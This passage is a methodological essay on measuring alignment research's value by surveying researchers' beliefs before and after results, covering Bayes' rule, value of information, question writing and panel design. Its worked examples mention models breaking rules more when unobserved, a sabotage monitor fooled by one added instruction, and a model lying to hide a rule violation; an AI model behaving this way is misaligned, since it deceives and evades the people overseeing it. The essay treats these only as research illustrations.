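# Measuring what alignment research teaches by asking researchers for their beliefs before and after the results

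## What it means to learn something from a paper

One way to measure how much a research paper taught its field is to ask a panel of researchers how likely certain claims are, have them read the paper's results, and then ask the same questions again. The change in their answers measures what the panel learned and, if the panel is representative of the research community, what the community learned. Most of the methods come from economics, psychology, statistics and forecasting. In alignment research, several groups have collected predictions before results came out, but none appears to have asked the same people for their beliefs afterwards.

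Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. In much of it, researchers experiment on current models and hope the findings will apply to more capable systems that do not exist yet.

That hope creates a practical difficulty for funders. The funder of a malaria programme can count infections afterwards, but nobody can count the accidents that a future AI system did not cause. If that system does turn out safe, it will be hard to say which alignment papers helped. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 survey that used a language model to sort papers at three large machine-learning conferences, counted 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. The count omits preprints, reports and blog posts, which contain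 much safety work. Its compilers also wanted to score each paper for its relevance to catastrophic risk, but did not because language models judged this poorly and even human judgements could contradict one another.

So funders use substitutes, and reputation is the oldest. Ajeya Cotra took over the technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, in late 2023. She told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that most of its grant decisions in this area from 2015 to 2022 relied on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She thought this quite reasonable. Working out a full case for a line of research takes a funder months, during which it makes no grants, and at the end it is probably still uncertain and still spreading its money across several approaches. But she wanted a considered reply ready for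 a critic who said that interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings, had shown little success in four years. A record of what researchers believed at the start of those four years, and what changed their minds, would be a good part of that reply.

Peer review and citations are the other familiar substitutes. Acceptance at a conference means that a few reviewers judged a paper sound and interesting enough to present, which they can do without changing their minds about anything. Citation counts are easy to collect. *AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports an average of 48.1 citations per article for the United States and 35.5 for China, for articles from 2019 to 2024. A newer substitute is uptake. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares 18 funding proposals by the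 chance that a named outsider will take some costly, publicly documented action that relies on the work. The post acknowledges that uptake differs from impact, but uses uptake because impact is hard to measure and people can reasonably disagree about it.

Belief change is also only a proxy for improved safety, since a paper can change many minds without making any system safer. But it is closer to a paper's purpose than other proxies are, and a funder can measure it within weeks.

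### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The credence she holds before seeing a result is her prior, and the one she holds after seeing it is her posterior. (Where the question is about a quantity, such as the size of an effect, prior and posterior are each a spread of credences over the possible values.) Bayes' rule states how the posterior should follow from the prior. For a claim *H* and a result *E*,

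$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

where *P(H)* is the prior, *P(H | E)* the posterior, and *P(E | H)* the probability of getting the result if the claim is true.

Suppose a panellist gives a 20% chance to the claim that models of a certain kind break their rules more often when nothing in the prompt hints at a test. A team then tries one such model with and without the hint and finds a gap. The panellist thinks an experiment like this had a 60% chance of finding a gap if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false, because the two sets of prompts might differ in some other way. The result is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28, or about 43%.

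If the team had found no gap, the same calculation would have lowered the panellist's credence to about 11%. The two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances of 28% and 72%, average exactly 20%, which was the prior. This weighted average always equals the prior, so someone who expects a forthcoming paper to raise her credence on balance has a reason to raise it now. A funder who wants people to learn can look for experiments that would change their beliefs substantially whatever the result, but cannot ask for one that reliably moves a reasonable panel in a chosen direction.

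Panellists don't have to do this arithmetic, and two of them may interpret the same result differently because they disagree about how likely it was under each hypothesis. The method records the answers they give, and Bayes' rule is a standard for judging whether those answers are consistent with each other.

### Four meanings of "informative"

Someone who calls a paper informative may mean that its result was surprising, that it changed beliefs, that it moved them toward the truth, or that it led somebody to a better decision. People don't usually distinguish these meanings in everyday talk, but anyone designing a score has to choose which one it measures.

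Surprise is how improbable the panel thought the result was before seeing it. In the example, the panellist gave the gap a 28% chance, so its appearance was mildly surprising. If the result instead had a 6% chance when the claim is true and a 2% chance when it is false, she would have given it less than a 3% chance, about a tenth of the earlier figure. Her posterior would still be 43%, because the result would still be three times as likely if the claim is true. How far people should move on the wider claim therefore depends on how well the experiment distinguishes between the claim being true and its being false, not on how surprising the result is.

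That movement of 23 percentage points is the belief shift, whether or not it went in the right direction. If the claim later proves true, the panellist has made an accuracy gain, meaning that her posterior scores better than her prior against the truth. If the claim proves false, she has lost accuracy because the result was misleading, even though she reasoned correctly.

Whether a decision improved also depends on what the options were and what was at stake. A shift of a few points can matter a great deal to someone who was close to choosing otherwise, while a shift from 30% to 60% improves no decision if nobody's plans depend on the question.

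An invented case shows how the four can differ. A company is considering a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent and flags attempted sabotage, and will install it only if the panel's credence that it is reliable passes 95%. The panel starts at 85%. Testers then attack the monitor and find no weakness, a result the panel had thought 83% likely. Credence rises to 97% and the company installs the monitor. The result surprised nobody and shifted belief only modestly, but it removed the doubt that was blocking the decision, and the decision was a good one if the monitor is reliable. Later, another team reports that adding one sentence to the agent's instructions makes the monitor miss half of all attempts, a finding the panel had given a 4% chance. Credence drops to 40% and the company withdraws the monitor. A third team then discovers that the scoring script had counted caught attempts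 as missed. The second result was far more surprising than the first and shifted belief much more, but it moved the panel away from the truth and left the company less protected.

Real cases are messier, mainly because the truth becomes known late or not at all. In 2025 researchers reported "emergent misalignment", in which a language model further trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A natural interpretation was that the malice in the examples had spread. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this area, describes further training on two sets of harmless examples, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones. Under the same kind of automatic grading, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) from the first model counted as misaligned, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) from the second. Another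 team had found 4.0% after training on openly misaligned code. The comparison doesn't undermine the original observation, but it weakens the inference that malice had spread, and a researcher who moved a long way toward that interpretation in 2025 may have to move some of the way back. Surveying a panel only once, in the week of publication, would have recorded a large shift but missed any later correction.

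Changes in decisions are sometimes easier to see than changes in belief. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The report's title mentions both negative results on practical tasks and the team's choice to give this research a lower priority, which is plain evidence of a changed decision. Whether the new decision was better depends on what the tool would have yielded with more work, which the team can no longer observe.

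Statisticians have not settled on one meaning either. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* reviews measures that depend only on a person's probabilities and measures that also depend on how much she values each outcome, and argues that the distinction is less sharp than it seems. Ginebra's *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (2007) still found no general agreement on what counts as a valid measure of the information in an experiment.

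### Where the idea came from

These measures derive from one that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. He applied Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which treats information as a reduction in uncertainty, to experiments. Lindley represented what is known before an experiment as a prior, then measured how much the data reduce the uncertainty in it. He deliberately left decisions out because he had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

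Half a century later, the physicist Bruce Knuteson turned this idea into a proposal for grading research. In *A Quantitative Measure of Experimental Scientific Merit*, Knuteson (2007) complained that particle physicists decide which experiments to fund by unquantified argument. He proposed scoring a result by how much it changes credence across rival accounts of nature. He had started by equating a result's value with its surprise, but a coin landing heads is as improbable as many physics results and has no bearing on whether the Higgs boson exists, so a coin toss should score zero. On his scale, the discovery of the tau lepton, which hardly anyone expected, scored more than all the other completed experiments on his list combined. Physicists had been nearly certain that they would find the W boson, the Z boson, the top quark and the Higgs boson, which was then still undiscovered. The failure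 of two big colliders to find new physics in the 1990s therefore scored about twice as much as those four discoveries combined.

These rankings rest on probabilities that Knuteson supplied himself. Writing thirty years later, he estimated that physicists in the 1970s would have given the tau discovery a one in a thousand chance. He granted that his figures were open to debate but thought most conclusions would survive reasonable changes to them. Even so, people who know an outcome are poor judges of how likely it seemed beforehand.

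A sequel, *A Quantitative Measure of Theoretical Scientific Merit* (Knuteson, 2009), weights each change in credence by what scientists believe now, as the best available substitute for the truth. A paper's score can therefore rise or fall long after publication. For example, Knuteson estimates that Einstein's papers raised credence in general relativity from about one in ten billion in 1905 to 2% in 1917, which gave them a low score at the time. Arthur Eddington's eclipse measurements of 1919 raised that credence to 90%, and the score of Einstein's papers rose nearly fortyfold, although Einstein had added little in between.

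In *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, Mikhaeil and Green (2025), writing from statistics and political science, propose to grade a study by how far it moves the research community's beliefs, whether or not they move toward the truth. They use the community's beliefs rather than the author's because an author may have expected a result that surprises all her colleagues. They leave truth out because, they point out, methodological critiques have overturned whole literatures before, so nobody can measure how far a belief still is from the right answer. As a result, a false finding and its later refutation both score highly. If a community moves to a new belief and then all the way back, their measure counts the distance twice, while a measure of progress toward the truth would show no net change. A journal might accept that because both papers deserved attention at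 the time. A funder has more reason to object, because it would have paid for two studies that together left the community's beliefs unchanged.

Mikhaeil and Green tie their measure loosely to decisions. They show that when a study barely changes beliefs, it also barely changes how good any option looks, for a wide range of things a decision-maker might care about. But a large change in beliefs may leave every choice the same, and if two options are nearly equal, even a small change can reverse their order. As they admit, the measure also doesn't capture whether the question was worth asking, which the funder has to decide before anyone fills in a survey.

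Mikhaeil and Green's best illustration is a study that a conventional reader might consider a failure. Researchers in New York ran a lottery among legal residents and gave the winners a voucher for the citizenship application fee. Some earlier studies, including several of the more careful ones, had suggested that citizenship raises income, but the experiment found an effect close to zero (0.074 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.121). Starting from a wide prior centred on 0.3, Mikhaeil and Green calculate a much narrower posterior centred on 0.11, which means researchers could learn a considerable amount from the result even though it was not statistically significant. But that prior was their own stylised reading of the earlier literature, and a second, more sceptical reading gave a different score. They suggest that in practice the prior could come from a pooled analysis of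 earlier studies, a prediction market among experts, or a survey that rewards honest answers.

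## Writing the questions a paper should answer

A panel can report a change of belief only on the questions it is asked, and a single paper can supply questions at three levels. A result question is about what the experiment will find, a hypothesis question is about the wider claim for which the experiment is evidence, and a decision question is about what a funder or laboratory should do. Answers to the questions that are easier to score usually matter less.

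In an invented paper on lie detection, researchers instruct a language model to lie in a few thousand short exchanges, then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell those lies from honest answers. They then test the probe on uninstructed lies, which the model told to hide that it had broken a rule during an office task. A probe trained on instructed lies would be useful if it also detected uninstructed ones, because instructed lies are easy to collect and uninstructed ones are rare.

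### From the result to the decision

A result question for this paper might be, "With the probe set to flag 1% of honest answers, will it catch at least 60% of the uninstructed lies?" Anyone can mark the answers on the day the paper comes out. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) builds a benchmark from questions of this type, using 17 models, 32 sets of training examples and 16 kinds of bad behaviour. The forecaster gives the probability that training a given model further on one of the sets will produce a statistically significant increase in one of the behaviours. That rule leaves little to argue about, but significance depends on the number of test items as well as the size of the effect, so a trivial increase would count as a yes if the test were long enough. The 60% threshold in the invented paper has a similar weakness, because a panellist could be sure that the probe will reach it and still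 have no idea whether the method would work on next year's models.

The hypothesis question is closer to what she wants to know: "Do instructed and uninstructed lies leave the same trace inside language models?" But it won't be settled by any particular date, and two people could disagree about what counts as the same trace. The writer can substitute a claim that will resolve, such as "By the end of 2028, two independent teams will report a catch rate of at least 50% on models released after the paper." That claim is easier to score, but it could turn out false just because nobody tried. *Quantitative cruxes and evidence in Alignment* notes that researchers sometimes talk past each other because their intuitions differ about some underlying quantity. Asking about the quantity itself (here, the share of uninstructed lies such a probe would catch in a typical new model) at least shows where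 they differ. A panel can answer a hypothesis question that never resolves, but it is then harder to pay people for honest answers.

At the decision level, a funder might ask whether she should spend $600,000 on extending the work to larger models. "Should" mixes beliefs with values, so panellists who agree on every fact may still answer differently, and no later event will prove any of them right. The funder would do better to work out what credence in the hypothesis would change her decision, and ask the panel only for that credence. For example, if the extension is worth $1.2 million to her when the hypothesis is true and nothing when it is false, she should pay for it if the credence is above 50%.

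The panel starts with 40% credence in the hypothesis. Its members think the probe has a 55% chance of passing the 60% mark if the hypothesis is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise their credence to 55% and a fail would lower it to 30%, so the funder would pay for the extension after a pass and decline after a fail. Paying after a pass would gain her an expected $60,000 (55% of $1.2 million, less the cost). The probe has a 40% chance of passing, so seeing the result before deciding is worth $24,000 to her.

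Decision analysts call this the value of information. *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard, who in 1966 measured information by the expected economic gain from the better decisions it allows. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) point out in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that this value depends on the prior. If the panel had started at 10%, a pass would have raised its credence only to 17%. The funder would have declined whatever the result, so the experiment would have been worth nothing to her.

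It makes sense to begin with a decision the answer could change and work back to the experiment, but question writers often do the opposite. In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained that nearly all the AI questions on forecasting sites were about how soon AI would reach some level of ability, which hardly affected his daily work. He wanted to know, for example, which recent interpretability papers would look correct and valuable in a year or two. He thought the problem was more a lack of relevant questions than a lack of good answers, and advised question writers to imagine a researcher's or grantmaker's working day and ask which predictions would change it.

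### The maze exercise

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) asked readers to predict what his team had found inside a network that guides a simulated mouse through mazes. Another group had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

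The team had finished its first round of experiments but had not published the results. Its members had written down their own predictions as they went, to guard against hindsight bias. Turner asked readers to copy a form into a public comment and complete it before looking at anyone else's. He also promised to publish the results whatever they were. Researchers seldom write up failures, so news of a coming paper is some evidence that its method worked, and he wanted readers to ignore that evidence.

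The form began with open questions, such as how the mouse would behave when the cheese was somewhere new, and then asked for credences, often at several thresholds. Some items were result questions, for example whether a simple probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Others were hypothesis questions, including whether the mouse had several goals that different situations brought out. One item was about control. Turner asked whether, in at least 75% of randomly generated mazes, the team could "easily" send the mouse to a range of destinations by hand-editing at most a certain percentage of the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Five readers answered it in the comments:

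| Reader | At most 0.01% | At most 0.1% | At most 1% | At most 10% | Not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 22% | 25% | 75% |
| B | 35% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| D | 40% | 62% | 65% | 80% | 20% |
| E | 1% | 10% | 30% | 90% | blank |

For the smallest edit, the credences range from 1% to 40%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about networks, but some probably comes from the form. Reader A explained that they took each threshold to include the smaller ones. Reader C's five figures add up to 105%, so C may have treated them as separate categories. The wording B copied lacks the requirement about 75% of mazes, and D used an earlier template. B and D gave the highest credences, perhaps because they were answering an easier question.

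On another item, whether the team could retrain the network into a "pure cheese-agent" with little effort, B gave 0.001% and E gave 80%. B reasoned that some wider range of environments would always confuse the mouse, which is a far stricter reading of "pure" than E probably had in mind.

Two items began with "We will conclude that". B declined to give a number for either and wrote "conclude what you want%". A asked what the phrase meant. To answer such an item, a reader has to predict the team's opinion of its own work, and the team can then decide who was right.

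The results appeared in March 2023 in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, by Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues. They set a single activation, about halfway through the network, to a large positive value, and the mouse then often headed for the matching place in the maze. That layer has 32,768 activations, so the edit changed about 0.003% of them, well below the smallest threshold on the form. Turner had guessed that the edit would work, but tried it before writing down a prediction.

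The item never properly resolved, so we can't conclude that D did best and E worst. Steering worked reliably when the target was in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere, and the team had not yet measured how often it succeeded. They showed three randomly generated mazes and described one as not very retargetable.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later reported a measurement, though not the one on the form. It gives an average of 0.647 across the reachable squares of 13×13 mazes after editing one activation. This is roughly the mouse's chance of making the right move at each step of the direct path, not the share of mazes in which it arrives. A mouse with that chance at each of ten steps would complete the path without a wrong turn 1.3% of the time, although it might still get there by a detour. Neither publication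 defines what would have counted as easy.

The hypothesis questions worked less well. One commenter asked why the team described the edited numbers as part of the mouse's motivation, when they might encode where it believes the cheese is. Turner replied that he counted changing that belief as part of changing the motivation. On the original form, B answered the item about several goals with "depends on your definition%". People would have to agree on what they meant by a goal before more experiments could resolve an item like that.

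Turner does not appear to have asked his readers for a second set of answers. He did record how his own credence changed on one wider claim, that similar edits could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. His credence began at 60%, fell to 35% on 4 March after some related edits failed on the maze network, and rose to 65% on 9 March after further results and some reading. One commenter on the prediction form suggested writing down what you expect to see if your assumption holds and what you expect if it doesn't, which would have made such changes easier to judge. Those are the two conditional probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, and they connect a result question to a hypothesis question.

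### Choosing questions with conditional trees

Turner's team based its questions on its own sense of what mattered. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which questions would matter most to other people. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

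Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee gave a credence for extinction, then proposed events that might happen by some earlier date and would greatly change that credence. The interviewee had to think each event was at least 10% likely. The best answers could win $1,000. The events, linked in order of date, form a conditional tree, in which each branch shows the credence the person would hold if those events had occurred.

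Few of the proposals were ready to use. One expert suggested "major progress in interpretability", and a separate team of writers had to decide what would count as major. They drafted several versions of each question, looked for cases that would resolve the wrong way, and adjusted thresholds when an answer seemed almost certain. This produced 75 questions, and superforecasters spent about a minute on each. Thirteen of the questions then went into a longer survey, with about twenty minutes for each.

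The survey answers gave the figures needed for a value of information. It differs from Howard's, because it measures expected movement in belief and takes no account of decisions or money. Write *U* for the ultimate question and *C* for the event that might change someone's mind about it. Then

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

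Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new credence *q* has moved from an old one *p*. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

An event scores well if it has a fair chance of happening and would change the person's credence in *U* a lot. Someone who is nearly certain about *U* has little uncertainty to remove, so McCaslin and colleagues divide each score by the highest score that any information could achieve for that person.

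For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. If that happened, they would raise their credence in extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By the formula, the answer to this question would reduce their uncertainty about extinction by an expected 0.0029 bits. That is 25% of the maximum, since someone at 0.1% has only 0.0114 bits of uncertainty.

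Value of discrimination measures how much a question is likely to reduce the disagreement between two people. It is their present disagreement minus the disagreement expected after they learn whether *C* happened. Their present disagreement is the divergence between their credences in *U*, counted in both directions because nobody knows which of them is right. The expected later disagreement is the average of that divergence if *C* happens and if it doesn't, weighted by a compromise between their estimates of *C* (the geometric mean of the odds).

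Suppose an optimist and a sceptic agree that the lie-detection hypothesis is 80% likely if an independent team replicates the result and 10% likely if the replication fails. The optimist thinks replication is 80% likely and the sceptic thinks it is 20% likely, so their credences in the hypothesis are 66% and 24%. They will have the same credence after the replication attempt, whatever its result, so answering the question removes all their disagreement about the hypothesis. If they had agreed on the chance of replication, the question's score could not have been positive, because each would expect her own credence to stay the same on average, and so the gap between them could not be expected to shrink. The score can be negative if the same result would move two people's credences in opposite directions.

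McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, using ratings from seven or eight superforecasters. Nine of the thirteen tree questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but there were too few questions for the difference to be statistically significant (p = 0.10). The highest-scoring popular question, at 0.28% of the maximum, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence. The highest-scoring tree question, at 6.34%, was about AI systems causing more than a million deaths and the world failing to respond effectively.

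The comparison favours the method, as one would expect, since nobody wrote the popular questions to be informative about extinction. The comparison is also fragile. The question about people losing access to banks and elections averaged 3.55% across eight superforecasters, but would have averaged about 0.5% without the one respondent at 25%. Informativeness also depended on who answered. The question of whether an aligned system of general ability will exist by 2070 scored 14.71% of the maximum among six specialists and 0.37% among the superforecasters. A funder who wants to know what alignment researchers learn should therefore choose the questions with their help.

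These scores also depend on people's forecasts of how their own beliefs would change. Many respondents at first gave conditional credences that contradicted their overall credence, and the survey software had to prompt them to revise. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would. A funder could make the same check almost immediately for a paper due next month.

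### Rules for resolving a question

Even experienced writers produce questions that nobody can resolve. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. The paper's system uses language models to draft questions and check whether each one is unambiguous and resolvable. It kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. A human expert checked 100 of those and found three that needed annulling, all because the data were unavailable. A government shutdown had stopped one source from collecting its figures, and in the other two cases the permitted sources didn't publish the required number. So anyone writing a question about a paper's results should first make sure that the authors plan to report the quantity in it.

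The writer should next name the quantity, the test set and what any percentage is a percentage of, then offer several thresholds spread across the range where the panel is unsure. Four thresholds show roughly how each person's credence is distributed, while one gives only a single point on that distribution. The writer should state on the form that a result past one threshold also counts as past the less extreme ones, and the form should reject contradictory answers. The wording must not change after the first person has answered.

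Questions that can't be reduced to a number need a named judge. McCaslin and colleagues used one for a question on whether an advanced AI system that plans and understands its strategic situation will exist by 2030. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had defined that kind of system, so the question resolves as yes if he says he is at least 90% confident that one exists. If he is unavailable, a panel of experts decides. Wentworth proposed a simpler version, in which a researcher promises that in three years they will rank several research topics by importance, and others predict the ranking. A judge makes such questions answerable, but forecasters are then predicting one person's opinion, which is only as useful as that person is well informed and impartial. A paper's authors should not judge their own claims.

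Every question also needs a deadline and a rule for unclear results. For a result question, the deadline may be a few weeks after the expected publication date. A hypothesis question may need several years, with an interim date at which the judge reports on progress. The writer has to decide in advance what happens if nobody runs the follow-up experiment, two replications disagree, or the study's measure changes. Counting all these cases as "no" would penalize people who were right about the hypothesis but expected someone to run the experiment, so it is usually better to declare the question void. A void question still shows how far the panel's beliefs moved, but it can't be used to calculate an accuracy gain.

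A cheap way to test a draft is to invent four or five possible results, including an awkward one, and have two people resolve the question separately for each. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. Turner's item about steering the mouse might come out of that process looking like this:

> The team will generate 200 random 13×13 mazes and pick one reachable destination at random in each. It will change at most three activations at the halfway layer, by a rule fixed beforehand. The mouse will reach the destination in at most twice as many steps as the shortest path in at least 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the mazes (give a credence for each). A named researcher outside the team will run the released code and report the count by 30 June. If the code is not available by then, the question is void.

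## Collecting beliefs before the results are known

A funder could survey researchers only once, after a paper is out, but they would probably understate how much the result surprised them. People who know a result tend to think they would have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Surveying once would still be simpler than surveying twice. If hindsight bias affected Knuteson's estimate of what physicists had expected of the tau lepton, he underestimated how surprising the discovery was.

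Slovic and Fischhoff (*On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, 1977) looked for hindsight bias in judgements of scientific findings. Their participants read the designs of several experiments. One group also read the results, while the other considered the same results as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to give the same result. Asking them to explain how the opposite result could have occurred weakened the bias but did not remove it.

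FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the first of these experiments. Chen and colleagues ran it with 608 people in 2021 and found an average bias of 0.40 standard deviations. If a panel's credences had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a bias of that size would move the average by 10 points. A funder who asked for prior beliefs after the results were known could therefore miss the whole effect of a paper that changed beliefs only modestly.

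The bias doesn't always appear. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (2023), first with 112 online workers and then with 166 psychology students. Among the online workers, those who did not know the results were more surprised by all four findings than those who did, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. The students showed no reliable difference. Before rating each study, every participant had to explain how it might have turned out differently, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment on historical events, with 890 people, and two failed ones, one of them in 2025.

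A funder has good reason to ask for panellists' beliefs early, even if hindsight bias is often small. Fischhoff, in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, reports that people misremember their predictions as having been closer to the outcome than they were, so panellists cannot reliably recall their priors. Warning people about the bias has little effect. Fischhoff thought this was because people immediately fit an outcome into what they already know and cannot fully undo this. He thought that arguing for other outcomes helped more, but doubted that it was enough and suggested going back to records from the time. A dated form that panellists complete before seeing the results would provide such a record.

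The form also establishes in advance what counts as a surprise. Fischhoff quotes the statistician Persi Diaconis on a supposed psychic who succeeded largely by never saying beforehand which result would be surprising. Some coincidence was far more likely than any particular one. Similarly, researchers who test a newly trained model for fifty kinds of behaviour will probably find something odd, even if each oddity was unlikely on its own.

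### Who should answer

The paper's authors know the question best, but they have often seen pilot results by the time a funder contacts them, so they should not be on the panel. Colleagues who have heard the result in a seminar should not be on it either. The funder should ask on the form whether panellists have heard anything about the project, so that it can set aside the answers of those who have.

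The only people who understand a technical question may be the few specialists who work on the same problem. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk about the Social Science Prediction Platform she was helping to build, Vivalt worried that hundreds of researchers would ask the same few experts for forecasts until the experts gave up. The platform was meant to spread out these requests, record when each forecast arrived and show over time who forecasts well. In a narrow part of alignment research, the specialists may also know a good deal about each other's unpublished work.

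The funder usually wants to measure what the wider field learned. Members of the wider field are easier to recruit, although some will know little about the question. Trained forecasters are used to giving probabilities and have less at stake in the answer. But if the panel includes only forecasters, their belief shift shows what forecasters learned, which may differ from what researchers learned.

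The right panel depends on the study. Vivalt wanted the general public's priors for a study of basic income, because the public's expectations were relevant to how recipients would use the money. She and Aidan Coville of the World Bank had found that policymakers gave systematically higher and more varied forecasts than researchers. Because policymakers were fairly confident that social programmes would work and researchers were fairly confident that they wouldn't, a study that found no effect would have taught policymakers much more than researchers.

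In *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, Evans, Petroff and King (2026) imagine two students with identical experiments and findings. One writes for a subfield that already shares the study's assumptions, and the other writes for an equally relevant audience that doesn't. They argue that the second dissertation is more valuable because it will change more people's minds. They want researchers to measure what different fields expect and use this to choose questions and audiences. That may be good advice for an author, but it creates a problem for a funder who rewards belief shifts, since an applicant could look for the panel that knows least about the subject. The funder should choose the panel herself, before anyone knows the result.

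For a paper on lie detection, the person running the survey might randomly select 30 researchers who recently published alignment papers and add ten specialists in detecting deception. She should report the two groups separately, because a pooled figure would hide differences between them. If the specialists' confidence in the paper's claim rises from 60% to 65% and the others' rises from 20% to 60%, the paper mostly spread knowledge that specialists already had.

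### One probability or a whole distribution

For a hypothesis that is either true or false, a panellist needs to give only one probability. A question about a quantity, such as the share of uninstructed lies that the lie-detection probe will catch, can be asked in more than one way. A panellist can quickly give a single probability that the probe will catch at least 60% of these lies, but one who gives a probability of 30% may expect it to catch 55% or 5%.

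Another option is to ask for quantiles, the values below which the panellist thinks the result has a given chance of falling. She might say that there is a 10% chance of a catch rate below 20%, a 50% chance of one below 45% and a 90% chance of one below 75%. Or the form could divide the range into bins and ask for the chance of each. A panellist with roughly the same beliefs might answer as follows:

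| Catch rate | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 5% |

Quantiles let panellists name their own values, so the form doesn't hint at the answer. But some people find percentiles confusing, and three percentiles reveal little about how likely panellists think extreme results are. Bins are easier to check, because the chances must add up to 100%, and the organiser can read off the chance of passing 60% directly. But if most of the bins lie between 70% and 80%, the panel will guess that the result does too. Bins of equal width across the whole possible range avoid giving this hint.

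The form can ask panellists to give every bin at least 0.5%. By Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a credence of zero, and few people who write 0% mean that no evidence could persuade them. If a panellist gives a bin 0% and later raises it, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her prior and posterior is also infinite.

Vivalt preferred to ask for distributions because they record uncertainty as well as a best guess. Her colleague Dean Karlan favoured asking policymakers whether a programme would work, a question she thought they might find more intuitive. Alignment researchers use probabilities more often, so asking them to divide their probability among a few bins is probably worth the extra minute.

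### Alone or after discussion

Panellists can answer privately or discuss the question first. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panellists answer anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the panellists revise their answers. The coordinator may repeat this several times. The IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also begins with private answers. Panellists then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to clear up misunderstandings but does not press them to agree. They answer privately again, and the organiser combines the second answers.

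Discussion can improve forecasts by bringing out facts that only one person knew. But it also changes beliefs before the panel reads the results, and the funder wants to know what the paper changed. Suppose a panel starts at 20%, moves to 35% after discussion and reaches 50% after reading the results. Comparing the first and last answers would credit the paper with 30 percentage points, although half of that came from the discussion. The panel is also no longer representative of the field, because other researchers did not hear the arguments.

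Private answers are therefore the better measure of what the community believed. If the funder also wants the most accurate forecast, she can hold a discussion afterwards and collect a second set of answers. That second set becomes the prior for measuring how the paper changed that panel's beliefs. Either way, panellists should be able to ask what a question means before they give a credence, and the organiser should send the reply to everyone.

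Discussion doesn't always expose a shared mistake. Fischhoff describes two common ways institutions try to avoid surprises. One is to have several groups analyse the problem separately, but the groups may all share the same misconceptions. The other is to appoint a devil's advocate, who may give in to the group or lose its goodwill by taking the role seriously.

### How many people to ask

The necessary size depends on how small a change the funder wants to detect and how much that change varies from person to person. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of *δ*, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, she needs roughly

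$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

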